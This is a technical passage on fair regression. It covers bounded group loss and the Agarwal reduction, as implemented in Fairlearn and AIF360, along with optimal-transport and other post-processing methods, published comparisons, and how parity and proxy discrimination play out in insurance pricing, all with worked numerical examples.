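The user chooses the loss ℓ, such as squared error, and may set a different limit ζₐ for each group. The limits require a speech or face recognition system to work acceptably well for every group. In lending and hiring, they exclude a model that is accurate overall but badly wrong about one group.

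Requiring equal errors across groups would also protect the group that is hardest to predict, but a model can meet that requirement without helping any group, by getting worse at predicting the others. Bounded group loss sets only an upper limit on each group's error, so a group's error can never be too small.

### Which limits matter

Suppose an insurer has to predict the same yearly claims for all its customers, because no feature it may use tells them apart. Group 1 has 80% of the customers and claims that average €200. Group 2's claims average €400. Claims also vary within each group. In hundreds of euros, the variance is 4 in group 1 and 9 in group 2, and no prediction can remove this part of the squared error. If the insurer predicts u for everyone, the average squared errors are

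4 + (u − 2)² in group 1 and 9 + (u − 4)² in group 2.

Ordinary least squares picks the overall average, u = 2.4. The table shows the best prediction under different limits.

| Limit ζ | Prediction | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Overall error | Multiplier on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.56 or more | €240 | 4.16 | 11.56 | 5.64 | 0 |
| 10 | €300 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 0.6 |
| 9.16 | €360 | 6.56 | 9.16 | 7.08 | 3 |
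| 9 | €400 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 8.20 | No finite value |
| Below 9 | Impossible | | | | |

A limit of 11.56 or more changes nothing. A limit between 9 and 11.56 moves the prediction towards group 2's average, which lowers group 2's error but raises group 1's. Equal errors would require a prediction of €425, which gives both groups an error of 9.06, higher than either group's error at €400.

The lowest possible limit, 9, is also the lowest error that the worse-off group can have. Lowering the limit ζ until no model can meet it therefore finds the model that minimises the worst group's loss, a goal known as max-min fairness. Higher limits compromise between that goal and overall accuracy. For example, if the overall error may not exceed 6, the lowest possible error for the worst group is 10, and the best prediction is again €300.

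If the insurer could use group membership, it would predict €200 for group 1 and €400 for group 2, with errors of 4 and 9. Ordinary training would already find these predictions, so any limit on the errors would be either impossible to meet or already met. The rule makes a difference only when the groups share a model that can't fit both of them well, because it is too simple or can't use group membership. With separate predictions, even the smallest possible ζ leaves group 2's error more than twice group 1's, which contradicts a remark in Fairlearn's user guide that a reasonably small ζ makes the losses of all groups very similar.

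Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating an impossible limit as a sign that the insurer needs more data on the group or more informative features. In this example more data would not help, because the insurer already knows group 2's average. It needs a feature, such as annual mileage, that explains part of the variance of 9.

### Algorithm 2

Agarwal and colleagues enforce the rule with their Algorithm 2, which uses the same game between models and penalties. There is only one multiplier per group, since nothing penalises a low error:

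L(Q, λ) = loss(Q) + Σₐ λₐ·(lossₐ(Q) − ζₐ).

For fixed multipliers, the model player has to minimise

(1/n)·Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) + Σₐ (λₐ/nₐ)·Σ_{i in group a} ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)),

where n is the number of people and nₐ the number in group a. A person in group a therefore enters training with weight 1/n + λₐ/nₐ. The outcomes stay as they are, unlike in classification, where a penalty could flip a label, or in mean parity, where it shifted the targets. Any regression program that accepts weights can do this job.

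In the example, a limit of 10 leads to a multiplier of 0.6 on group 2. Group 2 has 0.2n people, so each has weight 1/n + 3/n = 4/n, four times the weight of someone in group 1. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the weighted average of their claims is €300, as in the table.

The algorithm needs no grid of thresholds, because the objective and the constraints use the same loss. The base learner can also often find the exact best reply, so the proof's assumption of a perfect learner is realistic here. Weighted least squares finds it for a linear model, whereas the learners for classification and for full demographic parity could usually only approximate it.

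The loop stops after at most

4B²·ln(|A| + 1)/ν²

rounds. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this is about 4.4 million rounds, compared with 81 million for demographic parity on 40 thresholds.

In its last step, Algorithm 2 checks the finished mixture and returns nothing if any group's loss exceeds its limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. The parity algorithm has no such step, because a model can always achieve parity by predicting the same number for everyone. A limit on error may be impossible to meet, and the check is needed because the game has a saddle point even then. As in classification, an excess above (1 + 2ν)/B is possible only if no mixture meets every limit on the training data.

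The check can miss a limit that is slightly too strict. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the tolerance is 0.0102 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. If the worst group's loss can't go below 0.105, a user who sets the limit at 0.10 may still get a mixture, but one who sets it at 0.09 won't get one.

The theorem for new people has the same form as the one for parity, with the added result that if the program returns nothing, then with high probability no mixture meets the limits in the population. The user again has to loosen the limits on the training data to allow for sampling error. With two groups and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.037 for a group of 20,000 and 0.37 for a group of 200, before adding a term for the model's flexibility. Half the squared error never exceeds 0.5 on this scale, so the theorem barely limits the smaller group's error.

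A very large insurance claim causes more trouble here than under demographic parity, because it can dominate a group's average error and make an otherwise reasonable limit impossible to meet. Suppose group 2 has 1,000 customers with a predicted claim of €300 each, and one of them claims €100,000. In the units of the table, that claim alone adds 994 to the group's average squared error, which would otherwise be about 10.

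The simple weights also make the method easy to adapt. *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) extends it to federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. A group's loss is a sum over people, so each device or institution can compute its part from its own data.

### Equal errors with unequal predictions

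Bounded group loss does not directly limit the gap between groups' predictions. Suppose claims average €200 in group 1 and €400 in group 2, and half the customers in each group claim €100 more than their group's average while the other half claim €100 less. The table shows four models that predict one amount per group, with squared errors again calculated from amounts in hundreds of euros.

| Prediction, group 1 / group 2 | Gap in predictions | Squared error, group 1 / group 2 |
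|---|---|---|
| €300 / €300 | €0 | 2 / 2 |
| €250 / €350 | €100 | 1.25 / 1.25 |
| €200 / €400 | €200 | 1 / 1 |
| €150 / €450 | €300 | 1.25 / 1.25 |

Every model has equal errors in the two groups, but the gap ranges from €0 to €300. A limit of 1.25 allows the last three models but excludes the only one that satisfies parity. A limit of 1, the strictest possible, leaves only the third model, which has a gap of €200.

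The rule also ignores the direction of an error. In the second row, group 1's prediction is €50 above its average claims and group 2's is €50 below. The fourth row reverses this, but the measured errors are the same. If the insurer charged these amounts, the overcharged group would subsidise the other.

### What the libraries offer

According to Fairlearn's user guide, bounded group loss is the only constraint its reductions support for regression. The overview table in Fairlearn's *Mitigations* is easy to misread on this point, because it marks both reductions as suitable for regression and lists demographic parity among their fairness definitions without saying that parity is available only for classification. For grid search in regression, the table cites Section 5 of the 2019 paper, which contains Algorithm 2, not the parity algorithm.

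At first, only Fairlearn's grid search could handle regression. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*, a copy of the release notes, version 0.5.0 enabled regression in the exponentiated-gradient loop, added an `upper_bound` setting for ζ, and renamed the constraint from `GroupLossMoment` to `BoundedGroupLoss` to match the paper. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives 8 June 2026 as the release date of version 0.14.0, then the latest. The change list in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, written shortly before the release, contains no new regression constraint.

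A user can measure the loss with `SquareLoss`, `AbsoluteLoss` or `ZeroOneLoss`, where `ZeroOneLoss` is absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1. Fairlearn has no Poisson loss. `SquareLoss` and `AbsoluteLoss` require a minimum and a maximum, and Fairlearn clips values outside this range. In the guide's example, an outcome of 0.9 with a prediction of 1.3 has a squared error of 0.16 if the range is 0 to 2, but only 0.01 if the range is 0 to 1.

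Clipping claims at €1,000 solves the problem of the €100,000 claim, which then adds only 0.049 to the group's average squared error instead of 994. But the limit on that error no longer reflects how badly the model predicts large claims, which may account for much of the insurer's costs. Clipping also doesn't change the base learner, which receives weights and minimises whatever loss it was built for, so the user has to choose a learner that matches the loss in the constraint.

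Unlike the loop, Fairlearn's grid search doesn't test the model it picks against the limit ζ. As in classification, it picks a model by a weighted sum, here of overall loss and worst group loss. In the first example, with equal weights and a fine grid, it would predict €320, which gives group 2 an error of 9.64. It would pick this model whether the user wanted a limit of 9.2, which the model breaks, or 11, which a more accurate model could meet.

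The exponentiated-gradient loop does use ζ, but Fairlearn's code from before version 0.5.0 lacks the final check in Algorithm 2, and the current documentation doesn't mention one. Without the check, the loop returns a mixture even if the limit can't be met. With a limit of 8 in the example and the default cap of 100, the mixture would predict about €398, close to the prediction that minimises the worst group's error. This model may be useful, but users have to calculate each group's error themselves to find out that it breaks the limit.

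AIF360, a fairness toolkit that began at IBM, offers less. Its regression method is a wrapper around Fairlearn's grid search, where the constraint is called "GroupLoss", and the documentation of its exponentiated-gradient class covers only yes/no labels. An AIF360 demonstration predicts law students' grades, scaled from 0 to 1, from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The table gives the mean absolute error on test data.

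| Model | White students | Black students | Difference | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.0915 | 0.1173 | 0.0257 | 0.0934 |
| Grid search with 10 models | 0.0957 | 0.1034 | 0.0077 | 0.0962 |

The error for black students fell by 12%, and the error for white students rose by 5%. Judging from the averages, only about 7.5% of the students were black, so the overall error hardly changed. The demonstration uses a single split of the data and sets no limit ζ. Its constraint uses absolute error while its base learner minimises squared error, so the theory doesn't strictly apply. It also doesn't report the average prediction for each group, so a reader can't tell whether the gap in predicted grades grew or shrank.

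Commercial software follows the same pattern. SAP says its *FairMLRegression*, part of a Python library for the company's HANA database, reduces unfairness related to features such as sex, race and age. Bounded group loss is the only constraint it accepts, and its default cap, learning rate and maximum number of rounds are the same as Fairlearn's.

Someone who uses one of these reductions for "fair regression" therefore gets control over errors, as happened in one of the insurance trials described later. Fairlearn has another tool for demographic parity, `AdversarialFairnessRegressor`, which trains one neural network to predict the outcome and a second to infer the protected attribute. It isn't a reduction, so it can't be wrapped around an insurer's existing model. An insurer that only needs equal average predictions from a linear model can shift the targets and use ordinary least squares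 instead.

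## How fair regression methods compare

Fairlearn offers only bounded group loss for regression, but Agarwal and colleagues ran all their 2019 experiments under the other rule, full demographic parity. Later papers on fair regression often use the same three data sets.

| Data set | Examples | What the model predicts | Loss | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Probability of an income above $50,000 | Logistic | Men and women |
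| Law school | 20,649 | Grade average | Squared | White and non-white students |
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Squared | Communities with and without a white majority |

The experiments also used random samples of 2,000 examples from each of the two larger data sets, Adult and law school, for a total of five data sets. Half of each data set was used for training and half for testing, with 40 thresholds and a range of slacks. The base learners were linear models and XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees. The tree ensembles heavily overfitted the small data sets, so the paper reports XGBoost results only for the full Adult and law school data.

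The reduction cut the disparity a lot on most data sets and raised the loss only a little. The trade-off was larger on the crime data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating such a trade-off as a reason to check the quality of the data on each group.

On the tasks with squared loss, the reduction beat the linear model of Johnson, Foster and Stine, which makes predictions uncorrelated with the protected attribute. The test measured the largest disparity at any prediction threshold, which favoured the reduction because zero correlation equalises only the groups' average predictions.

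On Adult, Agarwal and colleagues compared the new method with the original 2018 reduction, which used logistic regression as the base learner. They took the real-valued scores of the 2018 method's models instead of their yes/no decisions. The 2018 method did slightly better, even though it controls the selection rate only at a probability cut-off of one half. The difference was statistically significant only on the full Adult data.

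This result is odd because the 2019 method minimises the loss under the same constraint that the test measured. With a perfect base learner, it could lose on the training data by no more than a rounding error. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to their two fast training methods, which reduce each person's cost curve to its lowest point. The explanation is plausible, and on Adult the version trained with logistic loss did better than the one trained with least squares. But on the small data sets, the slow version, which keeps the full costs, mostly did no better than the fast ones. The slow version is also approximate, so the experiments don't show whether the explanation is right.

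### Averaging the groups' distributions

The reduction's main rival leaves the trained model alone and changes its predictions afterwards. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Chzhen, Denis and co-authors derived the formula for squared loss in 2020, in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. For a person with features x in group a, it is

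f*(x, a) = Σ_a′ p_a′ · Q_a′(F_a(f(x, a))).

F_a turns the ordinary prediction into a rank, the share of group a with predictions at or below that prediction. Q_a′ gives the prediction at that rank in group a′. The formula averages these predictions over all groups, weighting each group by its share of the population, p_a′.

Suppose group 1 has 60% of an insurer's customers and group 2 has 40%. Each group has five equally common predictions, which average €300 for group 1 and €240 for group 2, as in the earlier example of mean parity.

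| Rank within the group | Ordinary, group 1 | Ordinary, group 2 | New prediction, both groups | Change, group 1 / group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €180 | €100 | €148 | −€32 / +€48 |
| Second | €240 | €150 | €204 | −€36 / +€54 |
| Third | €300 | €200 | €260 | −€40 / +€60 |
| Fourth | €360 | €250 | €316 | −€44 / +€66 |
| Highest | €420 | €500 | €452 | +€32 / −€48 |

The lowest new prediction, for example, is 0.6·180 + 0.4·100 = €148. Both groups now have the same five predictions, which average €276, so the same share of each group is above any given threshold. The riskiest customers in group 2 pay less than before, although their group as a whole pays more.

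If the ordinary predictions are the true expected claims, the mean squared error rises by the average squared change, which is 2,064 squared euros. Equalising the averages alone would raise it by 864. The other 1,200 comes from giving the two distributions the same shape. An insurer that finds this increase too large can move every prediction only halfway, which halves the gap at each rank and raises the error by 516.

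The formula is optimal for squared loss for two reasons. The first is that the best method keeps everyone's rank within their group. Suppose two people in a group have predictions u₁ < u₂ and must receive the new values v₁ < v₂, one each. Giving the higher value to the person with the lower prediction raises the total squared change by 2(u₂ − u₁)(v₂ − v₁). In the table, swapping the two lowest new values in group 1 would add 2·60·56 = 6,720.

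People at the same rank in different groups must get the same prediction q. At the lowest rank, we choose q to minimise 0.6(q − 180)² + 0.4(q − 100)², which gives the weighted average, €148. Feng and colleagues show that the same average is optimal for probabilities under logistic loss. For absolute error, the best q is a median that depends on the noise in the outcomes and generally has no formula.

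In this basic form, the method needs each new customer's group to calculate the customer's rank within it. Ranking everyone in a single list wouldn't help, because applying the same increasing function to every prediction leaves customers in the same order, so a group that is mostly near the bottom stays there.

Feng and colleagues also assume that tied predictions have probability zero. A decision tree breaks this assumption because it gives the same prediction to everyone in a leaf. If a model predicts €276 for all of group 1, the method has to spread these customers randomly over a range of values.

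*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) presents a post-processing algorithm that is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee, up to constants. It concludes that practitioners can focus on improving ordinary regression and then post-process the result. Cruz and Hardt gave similar advice for classification, based on experiments.

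On real data, fair regression methods can fall well short of parity. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) applied the 2020 method to the law school data. The largest gap between the two groups' shares at any threshold fell only from 0.376 to 0.267, and the mean squared error rose from 0.055 to 0.061. Sampling error probably explains part of the remaining gap, and the experiment's division of the grades into 36 bins may explain more. The paper's own method, which doesn't need to know a new person's group, reached a gap of 0.235 with an error of 0.088. The gaps varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs, so the two methods were about equally fair, but the paper's method raised the error by 60%, compared with 11% for the 2020 method.

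Feng and colleagues tested their extension to other losses on the crime data, where it had a lower quantile loss than an earlier fair method and kept the disparity low. They also tested it on a health survey of 12,766 older Americans, where it predicted how many daily activities a person needs help with. Neither test included the reduction.

### Adjusting predictions without the protected attribute

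The 2024 method of Chzhen and colleagues works from X alone. It combines two ordinary models, η(x) for the outcome and τ_a(x) for the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a. Each value ŷ on a grid of possible predictions gets a score:

score(x, ŷ) = −(η(x) − ŷ)² + Σ_a m_{a,ŷ} · (1 − τ_a(x)/p_a).

The first term penalises inaccurate predictions. In the second term, m_{a,ŷ} is a net multiplier for group a at grid value ŷ. The bracket is negative for people who are more likely than average to belong to group a, so a positive multiplier steers their predictions away from ŷ.

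Suppose the groups are the same size and too many people in group 1 get a prediction of €300, so the multiplier for group 1 at €300 is 0.5 and all the others are zero. A customer has expected claims of €260, and the predictions on the grid are €200 and €300. With amounts in hundreds of euros, the squared error is 0.36 for €200 and 0.16 for €300.

| Customer's probability of being in group 1 | Score for €200 | Score for €300 | Higher score |
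|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.36 | −0.16 | €300 |
| 80% | −0.36 | −0.46 | €200 |
| 20% | −0.36 | 0.14 | €300 |

As with the group-blind correction for mean parity, the discount goes to people who resemble group 1, whichever group they are in.

The program draws a value at random, with probability proportional to exp(β·score), rather than always taking the value with the highest score. For the customer in the second row, β = 10 gives €200 with probability 73% and €300 with probability 27%. With β = 100, the answer is almost always €200. The randomness makes the problem smooth enough for gradient descent. It raises the mean squared error by at most log(k)/β, where k is the number of grid values, so a higher β is more accurate but makes the multipliers harder to find.

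The program finds the multipliers by taking one person at a time, calculating that person's probabilities for every grid value, and adjusting each multiplier slightly. This step needs only the person's features. Outcomes and groups are used only to train the two models, so an insurer can run this step on records of people whose claims and sex it doesn't know.

The method avoids retraining because it can assign any grid value to any x, so it can compute the model player's best reply directly from the score. The reduction can choose only among models that the base learner can produce. A company that has to use linear models might prefer the reduction, because the other method's adjustments generally make a linear model's predictions nonlinear.

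Chzhen and colleagues prove that the excess error and the excess violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled people. Small groups slow this down. With groups of 99% and 1% of the population, it takes about 50 times as many people to make the main term of the bound on the violation as small as it would be with two equal groups. Errors in the second model add to the violation, because the program can balance only the group probabilities which that model estimates. The user must also know an upper limit on the size of the expected outcome, which is awkward for insurance claims.

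The two methods also apply slack differently. The reduction limits the difference in the share of people above each threshold, while this method limits the difference in the share at each grid value, so small differences can add up. With 41 grid values and a slack of 0.01 at each, a group's share above some threshold could differ from the overall share by 0.20.

To compare methods with the reduction, Chzhen and colleagues used the crime data and 2,000 law students, and later added 2,000 people from Adult, whose age they predicted. They used 40% of each data set to train linear and logistic regression, 40% as unlabelled data and 20% for testing. Because 40% was only about 800 people, the program went through them repeatedly. They ran the reduction once with outcomes for the full 80% and once with only the 40% that had labels. The second case is the realistic one if outcomes are expensive to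 collect.

In the main comparison, the paper's plots show that the new method matched or beat the reduction in accuracy on both the crime and law school data. It was also far faster, as the earlier table of run times showed. The comparison is narrow because it used two small data sets and linear base models, and two of the five slacks for the reduction, 1/256 and 1/65,536, are practically zero on samples of this size. It is still the most direct test of the two approaches, because both aimed at demographic parity and neither used a new person's group.

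*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) uses a similar procedure for outcomes with several classes. It too trains one model for the outcome and one for group membership, then fits the correction to unlabelled data.

### Penalties and adversaries

Other methods add a fairness term to the training loss and minimise the sum by gradient descent. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and the first model's loss rises as the second becomes more accurate. A dependence penalty replaces the second model with a formula, such as the correlation between prediction and attribute or a more general measure called HSIC. Both methods can handle a continuous attribute such as age, which the reduction must divide into bands. But, as with any fixed penalty, the user must find the right weight by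 trial and error.

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* shows that a fairness penalty can fail to detect the disparity it is meant to reduce. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel built a data set in which one feature's average and another feature's spread changed with the attribute. Mean parity restricts only the use of the first feature. Penalties based on linear association, including a linear version of HSIC, couldn't detect that feature's pattern at all. Adversarial training didn't find the best trade-off between accuracy and mean parity either, but the paper's own method, which estimates the average prediction at each value of the attribute, came close.

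Results on real data were less one-sided. On the crime data, where the attribute was a ten-part description of each community's population, HSIC did about as well as the new method over most of the range. The correlation penalty reached the lowest disparity but lost much more accuracy. The experiments did not include the reduction.

### Recent tests that include the reduction

In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) compared the 2019 reduction with several other regression methods, but they scored all of them on equalized odds. Their main measure is based on mutual information, here the extra information a prediction gives about the group once the true outcome is known. The table below uses a simpler measure they also report, a ratio from Steinberg and co-authors that compares how likely a prediction is in the two groups, given the true outcome. The ideal ratio is 1.

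The paper's own method extends reweighting to numerical outcomes by giving each training example a weight of P(a)P(y)/P(a, y). The figures below are averages over 20 random splits, with linear regression fitted to the weighted data.

| Method | Law school: squared error | Law school: ratio | Crime: squared error | Crime: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.073 | 1.240 | 0.020 | 1.579 |
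| 2019 reduction | 0.075 | 1.099 | 0.024 | 1.134 |
| Penalty for treating similar people differently (Berk and co-authors) | 0.075 | 1.096 | 0.024 | 1.130 |
| Constraints on how pairs of people rank (Narasimhan and co-authors) | 0.073 | 1.113 | 0.029 | 1.166 |
| FairReweighing, nearest-neighbour version | 0.074 | 1.032 | 0.024 | 1.099 |

The reduction raised the squared error by about 3% on the law school data and 20% on the crime data. Agarwal and colleagues also found a larger trade-off on the crime data in 2019. The reduction removed more than half of the ratio's excess over 1 on both data sets, although it was designed for a different fairness rule. FairReweighing brought the ratio closest to 1 and also did best on the mutual-information measure, but Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the other methods was designed for equalized odds.

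The table gives only one result per method, so it doesn't show how each method trades accuracy against fairness, and it includes no measure of demographic parity. The theoretical support for FairReweighing is also weak, because the proof assumes that the features are independent of the group among people with the same outcome. Under that assumption, any model that uses only those features satisfies equalized odds even without weights.

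In a classification test, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a different weakness in the 2018 reduction. It compared the reduction with a new type of model on predicting income from Alabama census data. With age as the protected attribute, ordinary models trained with the reduction had the better trade-off between accuracy and the two rules based on error rates. But the reduction's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a high income gets a higher score than one without, dropped sharply. The paper attributes this drop to the reduction's randomized mixture of models.

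This result matters to anyone who wants a score, because a random yes or no ranks people poorly. It doesn't rule out using the models inside the mixture, whose real-valued scores did well on the Adult dataset in 2019. Neither of these newer studies tests the regression reduction on demographic parity, the rule it was designed to enforce.

The last table lists what each method requires. The times in seconds are averages that Chzhen and colleagues measured for one slack level on data sets of about 2,000 examples.

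| Method | Needed for training | Needed for a new prediction | Rule | Random output? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 reduction | X, A and Y | X | Demographic parity on a grid, within a slack | Yes | Many trainings; 175 to 378 seconds |
| Least squares with shifted targets | X, A and Y | X, with or without A | Mean parity | No | One or a few linear fits |
| Optimal transport | X, A and Y for the model; X and A for the ranks | X and A | Demographic parity | Only for tied predictions | Ordinary training, then sorting |
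| Post-processing with unlabelled data | X, A and Y for two models; then X alone | X | Demographic parity on a grid, within a slack | Yes, but less with a high β | Two ordinary trainings, then gradient descent; 0.8 to 5.9 seconds |
| Adversarial training | X, A and Y | X | Aims at demographic parity, with no guarantee | No | Joint training of two models for each penalty weight |
| Dependence penalty | X, A and Y | X | Zero correlation, mean parity or demographic parity, depending on the penalty | No | One training for each penalty weight |
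| FairReweighing | X, A and Y | X and A | Equalized odds | No | One weighted training |

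## What parity means when the prediction is a price

To price a policy, an insurer first predicts how often the customer will claim in a year (the frequency) and what a claim will cost (the severity), using a separate model for each. Boonen and colleagues use the traditional pair, a Poisson regression for frequency and a gamma regression for severity. Multiplying the two predictions gives the pure premium, which is the expected cost of claims. A customer with 0.1 expected claims a year of €3,000 each has a pure premium of €300. The insurer then adds loadings for expenses and profit, and may adjust the result for commercial reasons, such as how likely the customer is to shop around.

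A parity constraint can apply to any of these numbers, and parity at one stage need not survive the next.

### How parity gets lost between stages

Suppose half of each group has a frequency of 0.05 and half 0.15, and half of each group has a severity of €1,000 and half €3,000. Both models satisfy demographic parity exactly. The pure premiums can still differ, because the two numbers may combine differently in each group:

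| | Customers with low frequency | Customers with high frequency | Average pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.05 × €3,000 = €150 | 0.15 × €1,000 = €150 | €150 |
| Group 2 | 0.05 × €1,000 = €50 | 0.15 × €3,000 = €450 | €250 |

An insurer that applies the reduction to each model separately could therefore still charge group 2 customers two-thirds more. To avoid this, it can train a single model on each customer's total claims cost and constrain that model.

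Loadings disturb parity less. If the final price depends only on the pure premium, groups with the same distribution of pure premiums also have the same distribution of prices. Mean parity alone still holds after a loading of €40 plus 20%, but a minimum premium can break it. In the earlier example, everyone in group 1 had a prediction of €276, and group 2 was split evenly between €126 and €426. A minimum of €200 raises group 2's average to €313 and leaves group 1's at €276.

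Commercial adjustments can break both kinds of parity, because they use other information about the customer. Suppose everyone's loaded price is €360, and the insurer adds 10% for customers who usually renew without comparing offers. If these customers make up 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, the average prices are €367.20 and €381.60. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, criticise this practice because differences in risk cannot explain the differences in price. According to Boonen and colleagues, Maryland became the first US state to ban it in property and casualty insurance, in 2014, and seventeen other states followed.

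*Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) compares two stages at which a seller can impose fairness. The seller first estimates how each group's demand responds to price, then sets the most profitable price for each group. When the groups have similar market sizes and paid similar prices in the past, a small push towards equal prices helps consumers more during estimation. A small push towards equal demand helps them more when the seller sets prices. Requiring equal prediction errors allows two solutions with opposite effects on consumers. The ranking of the stages may not carry over to insurance, because the paper assumes that every customer costs the seller the same, and an insurer's costs vary by customer.

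Equal prices also don't guarantee equal access. If 70% of group 1 but only 40% of group 2 would buy a policy at €300, equal take-up requires a lower price for group 2. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) cites a proof by Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei that four definitions of fairness in pricing cannot all hold at once: equal prices, equal demand, equal consumer surplus, and equal average valuation of the product among people who don't buy it.

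### Actuarial fairness, solidarity and conditional parity

Under actuarial fairness, each customer pays their own expected cost:

μ(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a].

*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) gives the usual arguments for this rule, which are that it rewards people for reducing their risk and gives low-risk customers no reason to leave. US insurance law similarly uses "unfair discrimination" to mean charging different prices for the same risk. On this view, a price gap between groups is not in itself objectionable if the groups' costs differ.

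Defenders of solidarity reply that insurance exists to pool risks, so people who are expensive to insure through no fault of their own should still be able to afford cover, even if others pay more than their own expected cost. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the public tends to accept some pooling, provided prices broadly follow risk.

Suppose an insurer insures equal numbers of men and women, and knows only each customer's sex and whether their car is powerful or small. Three-quarters of the men and one-quarter of the women have powerful cars. The first row of the table gives the true expected claims, and the other rows give three ways of setting prices so that men and women with the same car pay the same amount.

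| Pricing rule | Powerful car, man / woman | Small car, man / woman | Average, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarially fair | €400 / €300 | €300 / €200 | €375 / €225 |
| Sex left out of the model | €375 / €375 | €225 / €225 | €337.50 / €262.50 |
| Discrimination-free | €350 / €350 | €250 / €250 | €325 / €275 |
| Demographic parity | €300 / €300 | €300 / €300 | €300 / €300 |

Zhang and colleagues define the solidarity price as the second row, E[Y | X = x], which pools men and women within each type of car but not across types. To allow prices between the first two rows, they require the lowest price within a type to be at least α times the highest. The premiums for each type must also cover that type's expected claims. For powerful cars, the actuarially fair ratio is 0.75. With α = 0.9, the most accurate prices are about €386 for men and €347 for women, and α = 1 gives €375 for both.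 Unless α = 1, the insurer needs the customer's sex to set the price, so values of α below 1 can't be used where the law forbids that.

Conditional parity requires equal average prices across protected groups among people with the same permitted features, such as mileage. If engine power is a permitted feature, the last three rows of the table all satisfy the rule. If no feature is permitted, the rule becomes mean parity. As Boonen and colleagues point out, permitting every feature makes the rule equivalent to leaving out the protected attribute, so the dispute becomes which features to permit. They want each permitted feature to reflect real differences in cost without acting as a proxy for the protected attribute, but many rating factors reflect cost and also act as proxies.

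The reduction can enforce conditional parity because its constraints may condition on features as well as groups. With two groups and a grid of 40 thresholds, conditioning on 50 classes defined by permitted features would raise the number of constraints from 160 to 8,000, but the bound on the number of rounds would less than double. The harder problem, as with overlapping subgroups, is that some classes might contain very few people from one group.

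### The discrimination-free price

In the second row of the table, a powerful engine adds €150 to the price, although it adds only €100 to the expected claims of either a man or a woman. The other €50 is there because owners of powerful cars are more often men. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich call this effect proxy discrimination. In 2022 they proposed to remove it by averaging over the protected attribute with fixed weights:

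μ*(x) = Σ_a P*(a)·μ(x, a).

The weights P*(a) are usually the groups' shares of all customers. For a powerful car, this gives 0.5·400 + 0.5·300 = €350. The price in the second row uses the groups' shares among owners of the same type of car, which gives 0.75·400 + 0.25·300 = €375. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler averaged German motor premiums over sex in much the same way.

The insurer can calculate this price by fitting one model with the attribute as a feature and averaging its predictions, without a game between models and penalties. It can also run a single regression without the attribute, weighting each customer by P(a)/P(a | x). A man with a powerful car then has a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and a woman with one has a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, so women count for half the total weight and the weighted average is again €350. With either method, the insurer needs the attribute to train the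 model but not to price a new customer.

The discrimination-free price may not cover total claims. Claims for powerful cars average €375, so a price of €350 falls €25 short. Owners of small cars make up the whole difference here, but Lindholm and colleagues give a health insurance example in which a shortfall remains. Women aged 20 to 40 have extra costs in that example, and the discrimination-free price averages 39.63 while claims average 41.25. The insurer would have to raise prices by about 4% overall or choose different weights.

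### Why avoiding proxies is not the same as parity

Lindholm and colleagues define proxy discrimination by comparing two insurers. The insurers have the same mix of men and women, the same mix of cars, and the same expected claims for each combination of sex and car. Only the link between sex and type of car differs. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices at both insurers.

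Suppose men and women at the second insurer are equally likely to own powerful cars. If the model leaves out sex, insuring a powerful car costs €350 there and €375 at the first insurer, so leaving out sex fails the test. The discrimination-free prices are €350 and €250 at both insurers. They satisfy parity at the second, where they average €300 for each sex, but not at the first, where the averages differ by €50. Whether the same price list satisfies parity therefore depends on who buys from the insurer. Lindholm and colleagues think customers would find that hard to accept.

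Removing a proxy can even widen a gap. Suppose instead that three-quarters of women and one-quarter of men have powerful cars, and that expected claims for each combination of gender and car are the same as before. Expected claims now average €275 for women and €325 for men.

| Pricing rule | Powerful car | Small car | Average, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex left out of the model | €325 | €275 | €287.50 / €312.50 |
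| Discrimination-free | €350 | €250 | €275 / €325 |

The first model uses car power as a proxy for sex. Owners of powerful cars are mostly women, whose claims cost less, so the model lowers the price for these owners. Without this adjustment, the gap doubles, and women pay more than men on average despite their lower claims.

A price can also satisfy parity and still use a proxy. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case with three correlated quantities, X₁, X₂ and A, in which expected claims are 2X₁ − 3A. X₂ has no effect on claims once we know the other two. But X₁ and X₂ together help predict A, so a model fitted without A gives the price X₁ − X₂. This price is independent of A, so it satisfies demographic parity, but X₂ is in the formula only because it helps predict A. The discrimination-free price is 2X₁.

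When the reduction enforces parity using only the features X, its corrections depend on how those features relate to the protected attribute, so by this definition its prices will usually also involve proxy discrimination. Optimal transport methods use the attribute explicitly, which is direct discrimination.

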